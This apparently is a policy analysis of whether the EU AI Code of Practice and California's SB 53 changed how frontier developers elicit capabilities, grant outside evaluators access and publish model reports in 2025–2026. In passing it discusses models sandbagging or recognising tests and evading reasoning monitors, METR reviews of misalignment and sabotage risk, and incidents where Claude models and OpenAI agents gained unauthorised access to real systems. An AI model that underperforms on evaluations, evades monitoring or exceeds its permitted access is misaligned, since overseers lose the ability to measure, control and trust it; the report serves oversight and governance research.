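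The number of attempts can matter just as much. Evaluators often report "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of independent attempts has a pass@12 of 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. OpenAI used pass@12 for GPT-5.5's hacking challenges, according to the Future of Life Institute. The right number depends on the attacker. A hacker can usually see at once whether an exploit has worked and easily try again, whereas a novice with twelve laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is correct.

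A larger computing budget lets a model reason and act for longer. UK AISI set limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) when it tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks. But more reasoning does not always help. On Google DeepMind's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse with its extended reasoning mode, Deep Think, than without it. Testing only with Deep Think would have underestimated the model's cyber capabilities.

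Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task may bring out abilities that no prompt can. This matters especially for models that anyone can download, because their users can fine-tune them too. The Future of Life Institute lists no fine-tuning meant to raise a model's score on a dangerous task in any of the reports it examined.

Refusals can lower a model's score, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained without them. This version can also score too low, because the change in training may damage the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. Developers can guard against both problems by testing both versions.

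### What the Code and SB 53 would each predict

The European Commission's Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and the resources to carry it out. Evaluation teams need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. In the Model Report, the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation.

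SB 53 does not prescribe an elicitation method. A developer that asks its model each question once, without giving it tools, can comply if its framework permits this and it reports the results truthfully.

If the Code changed its signatories' conduct, they should have begun using larger budgets, better tools and more fine-tuning around August 2025. Meta, which did not sign, should have changed less, although Article 55 also requires it to use state-of-the-art protocols. Much of the evidence would be in filings that only the AI Office sees. If SB 53 had an effect, all five developers should have described their testing more fully in public from January 2026, even if the tests did not change.

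Stronger models complicate both predictions, because a company whose model can work for hours with tools has a reason to test it that way even without a law.

### Model reports from 2025 and 2026

The best baseline is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It scores the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The three reports were published between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time.

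STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, results, comparisons with people and the interpretation of the results. On elicitation, a report should state:

- which version of the model the testers used, and how it differs from the released one;
- which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to get past them;
- how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and what tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning they used.

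For full credit under STREAM, the developer must add details such as the limits on time or tokens and, if possible, sample prompts. It can withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party that vouches for the work. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for a thorough report of a poor test.

All three reports gave some basic information about elicitation methods, but none met the criterion. They differed on expert baselines, the scores of human specialists on the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Their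 comparison is rough because one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, but it shows the risk much more clearly than a comparison with older Gemini models does.

The o3 report also shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

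For newer models, the Future of Life Institute's elicitation indicator gives the widest comparison. It measures how clearly a company explains its elicitation, not how good the elicitation is. The Institute lists the techniques each company disclosed but does not grade them separately.

| Model | Attempts and computing | Tools and scaffolding | Versions with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended thinking in most biological and chemical tests; ten trials per Cybench hacking challenge | Biology and search tools; a simulated part of the Firefox browser | Used in biological, chemical and AI research tests |
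| GPT-5.5 | 16 runs per hacking challenge, scored as pass@12 | Linux machine with hacking tools; computer and browser access | Supplied to outside researchers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think mode in every risk area | Command line and Python; a scaffold from METR for AI research | None listed for the company's own tests |
| Muse Spark | From 1 to 30 attempts on Cybench | Command line and Python, with freedom to install more software; biology tools | Used in biological, chemical and social engineering tests |
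| Grok 4.1 | None listed | None listed | Used in dual-use capability tests |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD scientists on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and with 12 on a newer test built from 52 protocols that experts had written out. On the newer test, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 per cent. But OpenAI had already rewritten ProtocolQA as an open-ended test for o3, so part of this work predates the EU duties. Anthropic also compared Claude Opus 4.7 with experts. The Institute lists no expert score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology question sets. Reed and colleagues found the same gap a year earlier.

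Anthropic also varied its setup by risk. It used extended thinking in most of Opus 4.7's biological and chemical tests but switched it off in the cyber tests, where the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. Switching it off hardly matters on Cybench, where the model already scored close to the maximum. On the harder task of exploiting Firefox, Opus 4.7 scored well below Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview, and more reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

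Developers that signed the Code did not consistently disclose more than those that did not. Meta, which did not sign, disclosed about as much as any signatory. xAI signed the safety chapter, but the Institute found only one elicitation technique in its report on Grok 4.1. Mistral signed the whole Code, but the Institute found no information on elicitation for Mistral Large 3. The safety chapter binds Mistral, however, only if that model counts as posing systemic risk. SB 53 could have encouraged Meta's disclosures, but it cannot explain why xAI disclosed so little, because the Grok 4.1 report came out before the statute took effect.

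### Better elicitation or a better description of it

A longer account of elicitation in 2026 does not by itself mean that a developer tested harder. For instance, the Institute reports that Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 specialised biology tools, but this does not show when Anthropic started doing so. It is also uncertain whether the descriptions have improved. Reed and colleagues used STREAM and the Institute used its own shorter checklist, so their findings differ partly because their methods do. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but they had examined only three, all from one spring.

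Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues (2025) studied for *Audit Cards* also left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. *Audit Cards* proposes that every report cover six things: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It also found that most regulations gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. The Code, which came out later, requires developers to describe the access and resources that internal and external teams received, but that description goes to the AI Office.

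*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) similarly concluded that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

Developers could check whether their elicitation has improved by running an old model with both the old and the new setup. A higher score with the new setup would show improvement, since the model is the same. ARC Prize made this kind of comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Without it, readers cannot tell from the public record whether developers' elicitation of biological and chemical capabilities improved after August 2025. The evidence is better for cyber risk, because a simulated attack on a whole network requires longer runs and more tools than a single hacking puzzle, so the setup had to change with the test. Stronger models were the main reason that both changed.

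Even proof that companies now report more fully would not show that the law caused the change. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard, in August 2025, the same month the EU duties began, so a company that improved its reports afterwards may have been following STREAM instead.

### OpenAI's lower bound

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says that it treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Better scaffolding or prompting may reveal more after release. OpenAI held this view before the EU duties began. Reed and colleagues quote the April 2025 report on o3, in which OpenAI described its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

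If a score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, it can show that the model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Yet OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. These positions are consistent only if OpenAI leaves a large enough margin between the measured score and the threshold. It promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not say how large they are. It also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, as it did while GPT-6 Astra was in testing. That is cautious, but it gives testers no way to find out how far a model's true ability exceeds its score.

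A developer could apply this principle by raising the budget in steps and publishing the full curve of scores against budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit. The developer could also repeat the elicitation at fixed intervals after release, using whatever tools have appeared since. OpenAI's framework says that risk assessment may continue after deployment, but its section on accepting risk requires no such curve and sets no schedule for repeating the elicitation.

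Meta's published range of 1 to 30 attempts on Cybench comes closer to this design. Meta also called the results of its most sensitive biological and chemical tests a lower-bound estimate, because it ran them on an isolated computing cluster without external tools. Isolation protects dangerous material but removes tools that a real attacker would have.

### When a model recognises a test

Better tools and larger budgets help a model that is trying to succeed, but they do much less if it has detected the test and is deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning, which the Code lists among the possible remedies, may recover a hidden ability by training the model to do the task well. If the score stays low, however, the testers still cannot be sure that the ability is absent.

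Developers check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area, and its staff read transcripts from some tests for signs that the model had detected it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging and strategic deception.

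Reading transcripts works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control suggest when that might stop being true. At the lowest tier, a model can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may underperform when instructed. At the next tier, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. Evaluators could put little weight on a clean transcript or a low score from a model at that level.

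In tests of behaviour, the same awareness can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-6 Astra never went after the planted target in OpenAI's test. It may have respected the limits of its task or recognised the trap, and the zero alone does not show which. The result for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, differs between OpenAI's documents. The system card gives 55.4 per cent at maximum reasoning effort, while the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent and states no reasoning effort alongside the figure.

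Developers can use more realistic tests, which a model should find harder to recognise as tests than artificial puzzles. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model redo parts of real coding sessions from inside the company and simulated the replies from the software tools. But this method measures how the model tends to behave in ordinary work, so it cannot show the most the model could do for someone determined to misuse it.

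## Who is allowed to test the models

A developer that tests its own model picks the prompts, reads the transcripts and decides what to publish. Outsiders can check this work only as far as the developer gives them access. Signatories to the European Commission's Code commit to using independent evaluators for most new flagship models, while SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent of outsiders' involvement. If the Code changed conduct, its signatories should have brought in more outside evaluators since August 2025 or given them more access.

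### The parts of access

A developer may be generous with one part of access and strict with another.

- Timing: a tester who gets the model before release can still influence the safeguards or the release decision. Early access has a drawback, because the company may go on training the model after the tests end.
- Length of time: a few days may be enough to run an existing set of questions, but building a new test and fixing its faults takes weeks.
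- Safeguards: a developer can switch off the filters around a model, or supply a helpful-only version that does not refuse. It can also go further and open up the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) or its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer).
- Internal information: this includes training records, the design of monitoring systems, logs of past incidents and interviews with staff.
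- Computing budget: a cap on queries limits how many attempts a tester can make and how long each can run.
- Freedom to publish: the developer may have a veto, a right to redact, or no say at all.

### Government institutes

The US institute began its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, before any of the risk-assessment laws applied. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By then, the government had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said these partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.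 Neither source mentions an agreement with Meta.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet released. NIST said developers frequently gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing matters for weapons risks because a tester who cannot consult secret information may be unable to judge whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate.

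NIST did not break down the figure of 40 by company, model or year, or give the length or results of the tests, so the figure cannot show whether testing increased after the EU duties began. Results often stay private too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US and UK institutes prefer not to make public the full findings of some of their tests.

UK AISI has had unusually deep access to OpenAI's safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both government institutes early access, and both tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. UK AISI also received prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, the company's policy on biological content and the monitoring models' written reasoning, which let its testers look for weak points directly instead of guessing at them. In its answer to the Institute's survey, Anthropic named UK AISI as its outside tester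 for cyber risk.

These arrangements depend on politics as well as on the companies' consent. Axios reported that CAISI had been expected to shift from safety towards speeding up AI when Donald Trump returned to office. It kept testing models, but its director, Chris Fall, took over after his predecessor was reportedly pushed out within four days.

### How voluntary US testing remained after June 2026

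In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The next day, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. Its main proposal was a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, according to an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The proposal suggests that OpenAI did not think the government already required such evaluations, although it presumably drafted most of the plan before the order came out. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

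The government then showed that it could stop a model without a law on testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that turned CAISI away would be refusing the department that had just suspended a competitor's product, even if the refusal broke no law. The agreements are therefore less voluntary in practice than they are formally. This pressure cannot explain why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May, but it may help explain why companies would keep cooperating. It comes from national security policy and export controls, and would exist without the AI Act or SB 53.

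### Private evaluators before a release

Most developers also have private companies and nonprofits test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that they had commissioned outside testing of their leading models before release. OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. OpenAI said that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for scheming and deception, Irregular tested its hacking ability and SecureBio tested its biological capabilities, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break its safeguards. Meta named eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Deloitte.

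Outside evaluators differ in how independent they are of the developers. OpenAI described CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It described Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties to it. OpenAI gives all its outside assessors free use of its models for their assessments and does not regard this as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators but says that the payment never depends on their conclusions. A fee does not make an evaluator dishonest, but a small testing firm has only a handful of frontier developers as possible clients and good reason to want repeat work from them.

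Outside testers also differ in what they can do with the model. OpenAI gave some of them a helpful-only version and, where they needed it, the model's visible reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind switched off only the filters relevant to each tester's subject, so any refusals built in by training would have remained. Both companies gave testers higher query limits than they gave customers.

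The tests were shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the Code gives as an example but does not require. Two companies reported that the longest continuous access they gave any outside evaluator was "more than two weeks", although "more than three weeks" was also an option.

Outside tests can finish before a model's release and still come too late to inform decisions about its internal use. Many of OpenAI's own teams were using its model before the outside tests it reported had finished, and those tests had not yet informed any decision about that use. If a model can sabotage research or break into company systems, the danger begins with internal use. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tests and the release, so the evaluators examined a slightly different model from the one customers received.

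Developers also control much of what the public learns about these tests. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system card. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the evaluators' findings and decides what the summary includes. An evaluator with unfavorable pre-release results may therefore have to rely on the company to report them, or repeat the tests after the release.

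### METR's work inside the companies

METR has moved from testing finished models to examining how companies use them internally and whether their safety arguments are sound. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. For the review, METR read unredacted drafts, received written answers and interviewed staff.

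In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might start operating outside its control. Unlike the outside tests described in system cards, it was not tied to a product release. xAI did not take part. Later that year, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described three weeks of deep access at OpenAI.

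METR's reviews of Anthropic show most clearly what outsiders can learn from unpublished material. In March 2026, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report presented its evidence clearly overall. In May, however, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was little risk of a catastrophe from models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

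#### What METR saw in October 2026

The next review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that the resulting risk of catastrophe was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

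The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so a more capable model would weaken their argument. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their doubts rested partly on examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report and made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

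#### Employee-like access

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for METR. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether something falls into one of them. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

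METR published its first results from this closer look on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the system cards could hardly have challenged Anthropic on this point with confidence.

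The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

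Between the two reviews, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR could publish, yet readers of the November study saw less of the reasoning. This is because the more a tester sees, the more of the tester's evidence a company will want to keep from competitors. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment where they can't check its evidence, so METR's independence matters more.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, the essay came out a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and METR's criticisms in May, October and November make it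 hard to believe that METR simply approves what Anthropic writes. The essay's argument about authority is stronger, because Anthropic took on this commitment unilaterally. Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, staff collecting material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them. The company then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

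The same incidents also show that outside testers who get a model without its safeguards need much better containment. All four happened in tests built by a single evaluation partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it was running without the cyber safeguards of a released model. UK AISI reported a separate incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

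### Evidence of the Code's influence

Google DeepMind's testing is the best evidence that the Code brought in new evaluators. The company told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which the US state laws leave out. It also checks each evaluator for governance and commercial dependence, which comes close to the Code's definition of independence. It commissioned these tests even though it did not count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship model under its own safety framework.

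But the survey covered only Google DeepMind's current model, so it can't show whether the Code led the company to use these evaluators or whether it already used them before August 2025. The other companies don't show a clear effect of the Code either. Meta, which did not sign the Code and so has no duty to use outside testers, named more of them than Google DeepMind did. Anthropic, a signatory, named only UK AISI in its survey answer, though it referred readers to its system cards for more. OpenAI was already working with the US institute in 2024.

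Anthropic pointed to two sources for its new arrangement with METR: its own pledge of September 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It did not present the arrangement as a response to European law. Both commitments are voluntary and came more than a year after the Code's duties began. If the Code had been the main reason for deeper access, that access would probably have come sooner.

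None of the companies named the AI Office as a tester. This is weak evidence about the AI Office's own access to models, because the companies were asked about organisations they had commissioned. The Institute also stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The companies' filings to the AI Office include external evaluators' reports, so some evaluations prompted by the Code may be visible only to the regulator.

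### What auditors need

Brundage and colleagues list what outsiders would need to vouch for a company as a whole, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of this an auditor needs depends on the scope of the audit and how certain its conclusions are meant to be. They also say auditors should choose their own measures, though a developer might prefer them to confirm the ones it has already picked. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know what developers have refused them.

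In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached only the first level and the top two were not yet feasible. They recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

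METR's role at Anthropic since October looks closer to the second level, because it covers the company's internal use of AI and draws on extensive private data. The usual pre-release test is still well below that level.

| Part of access | CAISI and UK AISI | Private testers before a release | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release | Before release; at OpenAI, finished after broad internal use | Ongoing |
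| Longest period | NIST gives no figure | Between two and three weeks at two companies | Ongoing |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Helpful-only version at OpenAI; filters off at Google DeepMind | Similar access to Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Internal information | Monitoring design and content policy, for UK AISI at OpenAI | Visible reasoning at OpenAI, where needed | Internal tools and extensive private data |
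| Publication | Some full findings stay private | Company approval for results from before release at OpenAI; company summary at Google DeepMind | No veto; redactions within set categories |

More access is not always the best thing to ask for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far auditors can make up for a lack of access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They varied how many of the model's internal layers the probe could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For each combination, they recorded the best score any probe design achieved, and they drew curves connecting combinations with equal scores. If a curve links high access and few queries with low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for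 the other.

How much access to a model's internals helped depended on the task. In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the internals. In the second, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different question. Access was decisive for this task, and the layers nearest the input helped most. The third task was to detect lies by four language models with openly available weights. Access to the first hidden layer back from the output made the crucial difference, while extra queries and computing helped modestly. For kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, more computing helped, but more access did not always help.

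These experiments used small models for two of the tasks, and none measured a dangerous capability. A tester who wants to know whether a model can design an exploit may gain more from a helpful-only version and a large budget than from the activations. The results are more directly relevant to testing for deception. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind reported giving outside testers the activations or weights before release, although Apollo Research was looking for deception in GPT-5.5. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three resources together. A company that refuses to open its model's internals could offer more queries instead, if queries are a good substitute in that audit.

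An auditor also needs some control over which questions to investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They therefore could not test their explanation of the breach by putting the same model in a similar situation, or pursue new questions that arose from the evidence.

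The small number of qualified testers also limits external testing. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI. While so few organisations can do this work, developers may be able to claim in good faith the Code's exemption for those that search for a qualified tester and fail to find one.

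## What developers publish about each model

For almost everyone outside a developer, the public model report is the only account of how the company tested its model. In spring 2025, these reports sometimes came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but had not published a model card by 9 April, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

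Google had promised such reports several times. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish one for every major public model more powerful than the state of the art, and to include the results of dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model.

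Other developers had similar lapses. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. All of these promises were voluntary, so the only consequence of breaking them was some bad press.

### Release dates and report dates

The table below compares major releases from before and after the legal duties began. The entries on outside evaluators for the spring 2025 models come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual report that scores AI companies on what they disclose. "By" marks the latest possible date, and a dash means the evidence is inconclusive.

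| Model | Release | Public report | Catastrophic-risk results | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | None by 9 April; detailed report dated 27 June | Not at release; in the June report | Not named |
| Llama 4 | By 9 April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | Not at release, by the Index's standard | Not named |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Yes | Named |
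| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Yes | Named |
| Grok 3 | By May 2025 | No risk report at release | No | Not named |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 18 November 2025, plus a separate safety report that month | Yes | Outside tests described |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | No | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | Yes, briefly | Not named in the card |
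| Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Yes | Outside tests described |
| Muse Spark | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Yes | Eight, named to the Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Yes | UK AISI, named to the Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, revised 9 September | Yes | — |

OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing risk results with their flagship models in spring 2025, before any of the legal duties began, so the laws could do little to make them publish sooner. Google has improved most clearly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the same month for the model's release and the card's publication. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for later models up to Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026, but it shows only when Google last updated each card, so it can't prove that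 every card came out on time.

SB 53 was not yet in force when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, but the European Commission's Code already required Google to give the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. Once a company has written that report, publishing a shorter version the same day takes little extra work. Google may also have been responding to the criticism it received in April, or preparing for California's law. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* had announced the planned transparency requirement on 9 July 2025, four months before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

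### The week before Gemini 3.1 Pro

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, the Gemini 3 mode that uses more computing power on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, therefore asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

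According to the Midas Project's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that users had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

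Google's launch statement supports much of that inference. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company as saying that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had first appeared a week earlier in Deep Think. Google's first reply had some basis, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the new model as based on Gemini 3 Pro. But the upgrade changed the model substantially, and the old evaluations could not show how.

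According to the card, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three situational-awareness challenges almost every time, though no earlier model had solved them consistently. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 1 matches a human reference solution. In one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Its cyber capabilities also increased. The delay left the public with a weaker model's results for a week, but it did not conceal a crossed threshold, because Google concluded that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels.

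If Google completed the evaluations before 12 February, as its second reply suggests, it could have published them with the update. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A developer that presents a major upgrade as a new mode of an old model can argue that the law doesn't require a new report, so whether a report is late depends partly on how the developer classifies its releases.

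### How much companies disclosed before SB 53

The 2025 Transparency Index gives the best broad picture of what companies disclosed just before California's duties began. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators covered the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

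The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

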